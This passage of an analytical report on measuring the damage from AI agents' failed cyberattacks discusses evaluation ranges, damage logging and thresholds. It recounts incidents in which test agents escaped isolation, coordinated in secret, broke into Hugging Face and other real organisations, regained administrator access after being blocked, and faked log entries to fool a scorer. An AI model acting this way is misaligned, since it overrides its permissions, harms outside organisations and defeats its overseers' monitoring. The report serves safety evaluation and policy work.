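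BountyBench also includes automatic checks that come closer to measuring damage. When an agent submits an attack, these checks test whether it has made the server unavailable or deleted data. In the flaw-finding task, a failed check counts as evidence that the agent succeeded. Evaluators could run the same checks after every failed attempt and record the result as damage.

### How far a failed intrusion gets

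AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Evaluators can use it to see how far a failed run got. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the range as a corporate intrusion modelled on the usual stages of an attack. In the results cited earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the range but completed 16 steps on average.

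A step count distinguishes Opus 4.6 from a model that fails at step 1, but it measures progress towards the attacker's goal rather than damage, so completing 16 steps could mean almost no harm or a great deal. Reading a password file and crashing a payroll server might each count as one step, and an accident that breaks something without bringing the attacker closer to the goal counts as none.

The harm also depends on how defenders respond when they notice an attack. In May 2021, criminals put ransomware on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the systems controlling the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution, and many petrol stations ran out of fuel.

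A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how evaluators could price a run that stops halfway. Suppose the simulated company has 500 employees and the intruder has got into 200 machines by step 16. The company sends everyone home for three days, at $400 per person per day, and rebuilds the machines at $500 each:

$$500 \times 3 \times \$400 + 200 \times \$500 = \$700{,}000$$

If a complete attack would cost $5 million, the halfway run does 14% as much damage, or $700,000. Ten such runs would do $7 million of damage with a success rate of zero. To make an estimate like this, evaluators need to specify what is on the network, who depends on it and how the company responds. The step count includes none of this information.

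In AISI's harder range, "Zero Energy", a model can also succeed without doing any damage. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems in a fictional company with much stronger security. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Gaining control harms nobody by itself, though someone who has it could probably delete the company's research or publish it. The success rate doesn't show whether the models would do either, or how long the company would take to recover.

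### Harmful actions nobody asked for

In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues), an evaluation that counts harmful actions outside the assigned task. The researchers placed OpenAI models in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises, where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the safeguards that normally block such attacks turned off. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no real system was at risk.

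Souly and colleagues looked for attacks on outside open-source projects, whose code other people install and rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage.

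The researchers also sorted each run by the furthest stage it reached. The first two stages are researching a target and preparing code, and only the later stages affect anyone outside the exercise. This separates a run's outside effects from whether the model solved its assigned problem, which a success rate can't do.

But the stages don't measure the size of the harm. The last stage includes attempts that the simulated project's maintainer blocked, and an attack on a project with ten users counts the same as one on a project with ten million. In terms of the expected-harm formula, the evaluation provides evidence about $q$, the chance of an attempt, in one demanding setting, but little about $F$, the average harm when an attempt fails. Agents in SCONE-bench are told to steal, so that benchmark provides no evidence about $q$ but some about the harm from success.

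The estimate of $q$ depends heavily on the setting. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated the reply as permission in 44% of runs. A human who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attacks.

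OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly one in 1,600 tasks and one in 740. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hard security problem. OpenAI grades its flags by severity, which is a step towards measuring damage, but the grades aren't estimates of loss. Astra was flagged once for reading private Slack messages and once for bypassing a safeguard on live software, and the damage from these could differ enormously.

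Souly and colleagues think that Astra may have taken some of its harmful actions because it recognised the simulation, which would make the rate too high as an estimate of real behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because some models say that they are in a simulation when they are not. Simulation awareness can also make the rate too low, so evaluators can't correct for it by scaling every result down. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier models in their experiments, and they think this may be partly because it more often recognised that its alignment was being tested.

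### Harm in wrong answers

Question-and-answer tests also give every wrong answer the same score, regardless of how much harm it could do. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes using wrong answers to find out what harm a system's errors could do. The paper addresses military and intelligence agencies, but the method would work elsewhere.

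An agency first tests the system on questions that resemble its intended work. It then takes the questions the system gets wrong too often for chance to explain, and asks what would happen if the system acted on its answers. For each harmful action, it lists the resources and permissions the system would need. Finally, it removes any that the right action doesn't require.

In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an AI assistant has handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification mark. An analyst with only secret clearance asks for a summary. The correct response is to leave out the unmarked lines, suggest markings for them and tell the analyst that a person has to review the suggestions. One wrong response is to mark every such line top secret without telling anyone, which keeps information from people who may need it. Two others could reveal top-secret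 material to the analyst. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong responses would plausibly involve. Taking away two of these, the permissions to edit the notes and to summarise unmarked lines, blocks all the wrong responses but still allows the correct one.

The method was proposed for choosing permissions, but an evaluator could also use it to measure damage by assigning an amount of harm to each error. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding back information costs $1,000 and a leak costs $1 million. A system that answers 80% of questions correctly and otherwise holds back information does an average of $200 of damage per question. One that answers 95% correctly but leaks when it is wrong does an average of $50,000, which is 250 times as much.

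Pistillo and colleagues illustrate their method on this single question and warn that benchmarks can be biased, unrealistic and incomplete. Multiple-choice questions also reveal only the errors that their writers thought of. More seriously, a system may give the right answer and then do the wrong thing. Järviniemi and colleagues simulated a situation in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was about to attack someone outside its exercise. As they added evidence that the target was a real person, the model became more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said it would cause real harm, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Testing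 a system with questions can therefore reveal some possible harms but can't rule them out.

### Recording the damage in one run

A damage evaluation could combine parts of these tests. Evaluators would first need a simulation containing things a model could damage, including records, backups, services and people who depend on them. In a simulated hospital network with no patients, they could measure whether an intruder gets in, but not how the intrusion affects patients. Evaluators should record a value for everything that could be damaged before the first run, so that nobody can choose values that favour a particular model after seeing the results.

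During the run, software would log the state of everything on that list. The worst state matters as well as the final one. If a model makes patient records unavailable for six hours and then restores them, the network looks fine at the end, but a patient may have died in the meantime. Here is what a record of System A's hospital break-in might look like, with some invented numbers added:

| What evaluators record | System A |
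| --- | --- |
| Goal reached | No |
| Worst state | Staff locked out of all patient records, operations stopped |
| Number affected | 600 machines, 2,000 patients, 4 deaths |
| Value affected | $30 million in cancelled care and repairs |
| Reversibility | Machines and records yes, deaths no |
| Time to recovery | 9 days |

Evaluators should keep the original counts of deaths, patients and machines next to any dollar total, because prices can change quickly. Xiao and colleagues' agents found a new flaw in a contract that would have yielded about $2,500 when they tested it in October 2025. The same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to take, so the loss could be more than seven times larger with the same model and the same level of skill. A separate count of deaths also lets evaluators report a result without putting a price on a life.

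Evaluators would have to try to reverse the damage to find out whether it is reversible. After each run, engineers or a standard recovery program could restore the simulated network from whatever backups the model left intact and record how long this took. Restoring the network wouldn't undo a leak if the model had copied confidential files to an outside server. The simulation might also have to continue after the evaluators stop the model, because harmful code that has reached other machines can keep spreading.

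Recovery time and most of the other damage depend on how good the simulated defenders are. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. A good response team might have stopped the models within an hour, or shut down the whole company for a week as a precaution. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

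It isn't clear whether assumptions like these overstate or understate the damage. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Evaluators can deal with this by repeating the runs under a few fixed levels of defence and reporting each result separately. If a model does $40 million of damage without a response team and $2 million with one, a developer can decide which case is closer to its customers' situation, which for a hospital with two IT staff is probably the first.

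### Combining runs

Across all the runs, evaluators would report the mean damage, the maximum, and the share of runs above each of several sizes, which is an exceedance curve for the test. They can use the mean to estimate $F$ once they separate failed runs from successful ones. A damage threshold requires the shares, which apply only if the model makes an attempt. Model B does $50 million of damage in 40% of its runs, so if the chance of an attempt is one in 1,000 a year, the annual chance of that loss is one in 2,500.

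Ten runs give very rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for 4 events in 10 runs is about 12% to 74%, so Model B's mean damage could plausibly be from $6 million to $37 million. For Model A, with 3 events in 10 runs, the range is about $0.7 million to $6.5 million. The two ranges overlap slightly even though one mean is nearly seven times the other.

Rare disasters are much harder to measure. In the earlier example, one in 500 of System D's failed attempts kills 5 million people and the rest kill nobody, so the true mean is 10,000 deaths. Ten simulated failures would have about a 2% chance of including a deadly one, so evaluators would most likely record a mean and a maximum of zero. If they saw one deadly failure, they would record a mean of 500,000. The maximum also tends to rise as evaluators add runs, so they can fairly compare two models' maximums only after equal numbers of runs.

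Evaluators would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-500 event at least once. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, that would cost about $250,000 for one model in one setting, which a large developer could easily afford. For a one-in-100,000 event, the cost would be about $50 million, and the developer would have to pay it again for every setting and every new model.

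AISI has released a tool that saves money by ending an evaluation once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping early loses little accuracy when the success rate is near 50%. But when damage is rare, the estimate can look stable through a long series of harmless runs until the first disaster, so evaluators would need a minimum number of runs based on the rarest event they care about.

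Another method is to split a rare event into more common stages. Suppose the model gains control of the backup server in one run in 20, and from that point destroys the backups one time in 25. It then destroys them in one run in 500, so 200 complete runs would produce this outcome 0.4 times on average. If evaluators instead do 100 runs from the beginning and 100 from saved states where the model already controls the server, they can expect the model to gain control about five times in the first set and destroy the backups about four times in the second, which is enough for a rough estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly restarted models from a point just before an attack, but for a different purpose. The method works only if the saved states resemble those the model reaches by itself, and it can't find a disaster that begins at a stage nobody thought to save.

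### Eliciting damage as well as success

Eliciting for success can make a model look less damaging than it is, as with the hospital intruder in the first section. Evaluators could avoid this by also measuring the damage from failed attempts directly. For example, they could leave the customer records out of the simulated insurer's network and see what each model does while searching for them. Every run is then a failed attempt, and the mean damage estimates $F$ for that setting. The scenarios in AISI's September evaluation, where earlier attempts had already failed, come close to this design. A model might realise that the task is impossible and stop, which would also be useful to know.

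These runs show what a model does when it isn't trying to cause damage. To measure the most damage it could do, evaluators would need to train or instruct a copy to cause as much as possible inside the simulation. Redwood Research says that a model trained only to be helpful may still have some aversion to dangerous tasks, which would lower its measured ability, and recommends including some dangerous tasks in that training. The same aversion could make a damage test understate the damage a model could do. For example, a copy might refuse to delete patient records when an evaluator tells it to, even though the original might delete them by accident during a routine update.

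The copy's results provide evidence about the maximum damage the original model could do, but almost none about how often it would do that much. Evaluators should therefore estimate the mean and tail of the damage from ordinary and impossible tasks, and use the copy only to estimate the worst case. Reporting the copy's average as expected harm would assume that the model always tries its hardest to do damage.

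Many models may also have the same worst case. Any competent agent with administrator rights over a hospital network can probably delete everything on it. The developer could then reduce the worst-case damage only by changing the model's access. If it replaced the administrator account with one that can read records but not change them, and kept the backups on a separate network, the worst case might fall from the loss of every record to a leak of the ones the account can open. Evaluators would have to repeat the runs to check this, because a capable model might find a way around the new limits.

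## What AI agents' unauthorised actions in 2026 show about damage

In 2026, while developers were measuring how well AI agents could hack, the agents got around the limits of several test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations. These incidents provide some evidence of how much damage agents do to organisations that nobody told them to attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

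On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.)

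The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks that many of them couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret code that each task required as proof of success. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their run and reject a code they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

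Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with this kind of test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators.

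OpenAI didn't stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI first found evidence of its agents' involvement a week later.

The agents had enough access to do much more damage. One of them found a key that could reboot or delete machines Hugging Face was using, but decided not to use it because of the ethical risks. Others changed a private code repository and proposed a further change to the company's source code, but the proposed change never reached production. If harmful code had reached production, it could have spread to the many people who download models from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as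 saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

That caution is less reassuring with hundreds of agents. If all 700 had the key and each independently had a 99.9% chance of leaving it alone, the chance that at least one would use it would be $1 - 0.999^{700}$, or about 50%. The real chance may have been much lower, because few agents may have had the key and copies of one model tend to make similar choices.

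### Damage inside OpenAI

Agents in these tests also damaged OpenAI's own systems, at least once by accident. On 4 July, they crashed the service that supplied their software packages by sending too much traffic through it. The crash must have been unintended, because they were also using the service to exchange messages.

OpenAI had received an alert about these agents on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

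From 9 July, agents also planted a doctored copy of a trusted piece of software where other tests might have picked it up. OpenAI found no evidence that any of those tests ran it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of a group of OpenAI's machines and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The next day, OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems.

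This sequence weakens Balesni and colleagues' point that an AI system mostly can't learn from its failed attacks. People noticed twice, but the tests continued. The agents told each other which methods had failed, and a later model built on their work. If attempts can build on each other, a low chance of success on the first attempt doesn't mean a low chance on the hundredth, and failed attempts can do damage many times before anyone withdraws the model.

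### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations. It had asked models to capture a "flag" (a hidden piece of data) in a fictional scenario, but mistakes in setting up the test environments had left real systems accessible. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model did so and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected in total. According to PBS, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

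IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes what each model did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded during the hour it was available.
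- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Opus 4.7 and the research model both identified the organisation they were attacking as real, but only the research model stopped. This difference comes from the models' dispositions, so a test of hacking ability might not reveal it.

Opus 4.7 could perhaps have used its access to leak the records, or to delete them if its credentials allowed that. The harm from Mythos 5's package depended on how long it stayed online. The package would have reached about 2,500 systems in a week at 15 downloads an hour, though a steady rate is only a guess.

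AISI had similar problems when it tested agents with live internet access. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

### Actual harm and plausible worst harm

The worst harms in this table are inferences from the access that the agents had.

| Case | Actual harm | Plausible worst harm | Link to takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Private code and data copied, credentials exposed, machines rebuilt | Machines deleted, harmful code passed on to Hugging Face's users | No sign of the motive, but hundreds of agents coordinated an attack |
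| OpenAI agents inside OpenAI | One outage, several systems rebuilt | Research systems destroyed or secretly altered | No sign of the motive, but agents regained control after losing it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials taken, several hundred rows of data reached | Records leaked or deleted | None apparent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious package on 15 systems | Many more systems infected and damaged | None apparent, though the package did spread to outsiders |
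| Anthropic's research model | Unauthorised access | Similar to Opus 4.7 | None apparent |

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives a dollar figure for the damage. If 100 people had spent a month on the response, at $20,000 each, it would have cost $2 million, or 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. These figures are invented, but the real cost would have to be 500 times higher to reach that threshold. One known cost is the roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the agents' records.

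No deaths or injuries were reported from any of these cases, so they fall far below the damage thresholds in SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the Hugging Face attack might well meet a damage threshold of $1 million.

### Why the agents did not wait

None of these systems could realistically have taken over, yet they took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. This is strong evidence against the general claim that a system too weak to take over will refrain from such actions. A developer that relies on that claim now has to explain why its own system would behave differently.

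The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence against the waiting argument, which concerns systems that seek lasting power. The agents were trying to get a passing score before their run ended, so they had nothing to gain by waiting for a later model with better chances. A system willing to wait for lasting power might have avoided the attack, and then it wouldn't appear in a record of incidents.

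Moral concerns rarely stopped the agents either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. In a rare case of restraint, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

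The agents also cooperated more than some researchers might have expected. Redwood Research had argued that reward-seekers would readily report one another, but some agents gave up their remaining chance of a passing score to get information for the others. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. This isn't a direct test of Redwood Research's claim, because the agents had no obvious way to report the attack and nobody had offered them a reward for doing so. OpenAI believes it encouraged this cooperation by training its models to work together.

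This cooperation affects the estimate of how many copies will act at once. If OpenAI ran between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, the 700 attackers were about 1% to 4% of them, which would suggest that any one agent was fairly unlikely to attack. But nearly all the agents that were in contact with each other at the time joined in, so estimates that treat copies as independent would badly underestimate the chance of hundreds attacking together.

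### Failed attempts, but not failed takeovers

OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. Wijk and colleagues found that, in the period they studied, the agents never achieved their larger goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer. Both can be right, because the agents broke into Hugging Face only as a means to that goal. The break-in therefore counts as a failed attempt to reach it.

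The agents' success rate would not have shown how much damage their attack did. Most of the discussion between agents concerned tasks that no model has ever solved, so the runs most involved in the attack would generally have scored zero on ExploitGym. Fortune reports that most of the attack's 17,600 actions also failed. The few that worked got the agents into several parts of Hugging Face's network.

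But the attack was not a failed takeover, since most of the agents studied were not seeking lasting control over anything. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or get hold of the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or the records of other agents' runs.

We can therefore learn little from these cases about $F$, the average harm from a failed takeover attempt. The agents were searching Hugging Face's machines for information, so they had no reason to destroy them. A system trying to take over might delete backups or incapacitate the people responding to it, which would do far more harm. It might also do less harm than these agents did, if it was trying to stay hidden.

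Damage can be large even without a destructive motive. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988, the student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He didn't intend it to destroy anything, but it copied itself far more than he expected and, by the usual estimate, overloaded about 6,000 machines, around a tenth of the internet at the time.

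The attack also showed that evaluators can't rely on an agent's own record to find out what it damaged. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had faked some entries showing what they had done. All the examples found were small tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Still, evaluators need to keep the damage log somewhere the agent can't reach.

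### Gaps in the record

The public knows about these cases partly because developers looked for them and disclosed them. IntelliNews reports that two of the three organisations hadn't detected Anthropic's models, and that the earliest cases dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own incident in July, Anthropic might not have started its review then. Companies that haven't done such a review may have had similar incidents without knowing it. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

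The number of uneventful runs is also mostly unknown. Anthropic had six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer doing a million such runs a year could expect around 40 intrusions, even though any single run would almost certainly be harmless. AISI had 10 in 122, or about 8%. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI gave its agents live internet access and counted unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic counted runs that reached real systems through a mistake. Neither rate is much evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

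Several of the systems were also running without some safeguards. Anthropic says its models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring it adds for public release. OpenAI had turned off some protections to measure its models' full abilities. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. No independent group has confirmed this figure.

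Those safeguards matter when estimating the risk to the public, but an inability argument should rely on tests run without them. A developer can still use the OpenAI result in a control argument if the safeguards are on wherever the model runs, but they were not on in OpenAI's own research environment.

The evidence about motives has weaknesses too. There was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made errors and sometimes described the attackers too charitably, and they can't rule out that it misled them. But the agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking in their reasoning, so a widespread plan to take over would probably have left some trace.

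### What the developers changed

OpenAI's response includes new thresholds, based on how seriously a model misbehaves, for deciding whether to contain the model immediately, correct the problem during training or correct it before the next training run. OpenAI is also developing severity levels for escalating incidents, with triggers that include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and breaches of another organisation's security. It expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they receive an alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

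OpenAI could use these triggers to stop an attempt before it does any damage, which it couldn't do if it waited for damage to reach a threshold. But the triggers don't specify an amount of harm, and OpenAI's plan doesn't revise the definition of "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. The plan therefore changes when OpenAI intervenes, but not which outcome its inability arguments have to rule out.

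Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic later paused some training, strengthened its security and reorganised to prevent further breaches. These are mainly changes to containment and oversight.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to test whether the agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, which would provide better evidence about damage. For example, investigators could rebuild the situation in which an agent found the key to Hugging Face's machines, run it a thousand times in a simulation and count how often the agent deletes the machines. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, and they had no access to the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it,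 encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers.

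## Writing a damage-based threshold, and when a model would cross it

The main practical objection to damage thresholds is that a limit on ability may be the wrong kind of limit, because the harm a system can do depends at least as much on its access as on its ability. For example, the agent that found a key to Hugging Face's machines would have needed little extra skill to delete them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

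The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 shows that a file with no goals or skills can do a lot of harm if it has access to many computers. According to CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners*, the cause was a defect in a content update for Windows machines, not a cyberattack. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of the world's Windows machines.

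Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, published an often-quoted estimate of the cost in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It counted only direct losses to the 500 largest American companies and left out Microsoft, so the worldwide total was presumably higher. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the estimate down by industry, with healthcare losing the most at $1.94 billion. Parametrix estimated that the same file cost an airline $143 million on average, about 24 times the $6 million it cost a manufacturer.

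A simple text generator from 2019 could have crashed the same machines if it had written a malformed file into CrowdStrike's update channel and the checks had missed the error, as they missed the one in CrowdStrike's own file. If a damage threshold of $1 billion ignored what a system has access to, almost every AI system would be above it, and developers could not use it to decide which systems to worry about.

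### Stating the threshold for a named setting

The reply is to state the threshold for a named setting, and Stix and colleagues give useful advice on how to describe one. They recommend looking at three things outside the model:

- The *deployment context* is what people use the system for and where. An army that uses a model to transcribe old documents runs a very different risk from one that uses it to select targets.
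- *Affordances* are the resources through which the system could affect the world, such as an email server or a cloud account.
- *Permissions* are the actions that people have authorised it to take. A model might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post on it.

For each affordance, they advise asking whether the task needs it, considering every action it would make possible, and granting only the minimum permissions the task requires. They also recommend checking how a failure could spread through connected systems, whether or not those systems use AI. The CrowdStrike failure, for example, spread between systems made by different companies. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) notes that the update came from an independent company and that the outage was not a Microsoft incident, but Microsoft's customers still lost the use of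 their computers.

Once it has described the setting, a developer could put a claim like this in its safety case:

> When the model works as a coding agent inside the company, with the permissions listed here, the chance that its actions cause more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths is below one in 10,000 a year. This covers all copies of the model together and includes both mistakes and deliberate actions, whatever the model was trying to achieve.

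The figures are only examples. The claim should cover mistakes because, as Stix and colleagues argue, some malfunctions would probably occur even if developers solved misalignment.

The damage threshold is the level of ability at which the developer can no longer defend the claim, with access held constant. That level may be very high for an agent that can edit only its own test files, but it is close to zero for anything that can send unchecked updates to 8.5 million computers. It should be that low because nobody should give such a channel to an unchecked system, however weak it is. Stix and colleagues go further on nuclear weapons and would refuse any AI system direct control of them, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

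A model can therefore cross the threshold without changing, such as when someone gives it an administrator password. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes.

A list of permissions describes only the access that people meant to grant. In July 2026, OpenAI meant its agents to work without the internet, but they reached it anyway. Stix and colleagues accept that future systems might persuade people to give them more access, or get around the restrictions. The setting therefore has to include any access the system could plausibly obtain. That depends on the system's ability, even if access may matter more than ability once the system has it.

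### Worst cases at chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar problem with chemical plants, where the harm depends heavily on how much of a substance is on site. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) made owners analyse a worst case, defined as the release, however unlikely, of the largest quantity of a regulated substance from the failure of one vessel or pipe. For most gases, the owner assumes that the whole quantity escapes in ten minutes, by default in a light wind and stable air, which disperse the cloud slowly. The owner then works out how far the gas would travel at dangerous concentrations and how many people live within that distance.

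Owners of all but the least dangerous processes must also describe alternative scenarios. EPA requires these to be more likely than the worst case, and owners must consider the plant's accident history when choosing them. The agency wanted the worst case to prompt discussion between plants and their neighbours, and the alternatives to help with emergency planning.

EPA first proposed that owners imagine a process losing its entire contents in an instant. Hundreds of commenters objected that this couldn't happen in a complex plant and would give the public no useful information, so the agency settled on losing the contents of the largest single vessel or pipe. AI developers would probably object in the same way to a worst case in which a model destroys everything it can reach. A comparable compromise would be the most damage a model could do with any single password or key.

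Under EPA rules, a process qualifies for minimal duties if its worst-case accident would reach no member of the public and it has had no accident with effects outside the site in the past five years. The owner must demonstrate that the worst case would not reach the public, which is in effect an inability argument with a damage threshold. Owners can sometimes meet that threshold by storing less of the hazardous substance.

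Owners may also count some limits on how a plant operates when they calculate the worst case. If a written rule keeps a tank half full, the worst case is a release of half a tank. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that such controls had been reliable in the past and that the agency hoped to encourage more of them. An owner who exceeds the limit without updating the analysis breaks the law. AI permissions could work the same way. A developer that claimed a low figure because its agent couldn't change live software would breach its own safety case as soon as someone granted that permission. But limits on AI agents don't have the same record of reliability, and an agent, unlike a stored chemical, might try to get around them.

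The chemical rule leaves out some serious accidents because owners don't need to consider how releases from several vessels could compound each other, as EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* confirms. An AI rule that covered only one agent at a time would similarly have left out the cooperation among some 700 agents at Hugging Face.

The fixed assumptions also hide differences between plants. Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* objects that the method ignores the gas's pressure and temperature and the size of the hole, which determine how fast the gas escapes. And because the method assigns no probability to the worst case, a carefully run plant and a carelessly run one with the same tank get the same result.

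### From credible accidents to probabilities in nuclear power

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission also judged reactors by a worst case, the *maximum credible accident*, which was typically the break of a large cooling pipe. It asked whether the containment building and the distance from towns would protect the public. It treated anything worse as incredible, although nobody had defined "incredible" numerically. By the mid-1960s, reactors were so large that melting fuel might break through the containment building, and regulators could no longer assume that the building would limit the harm.

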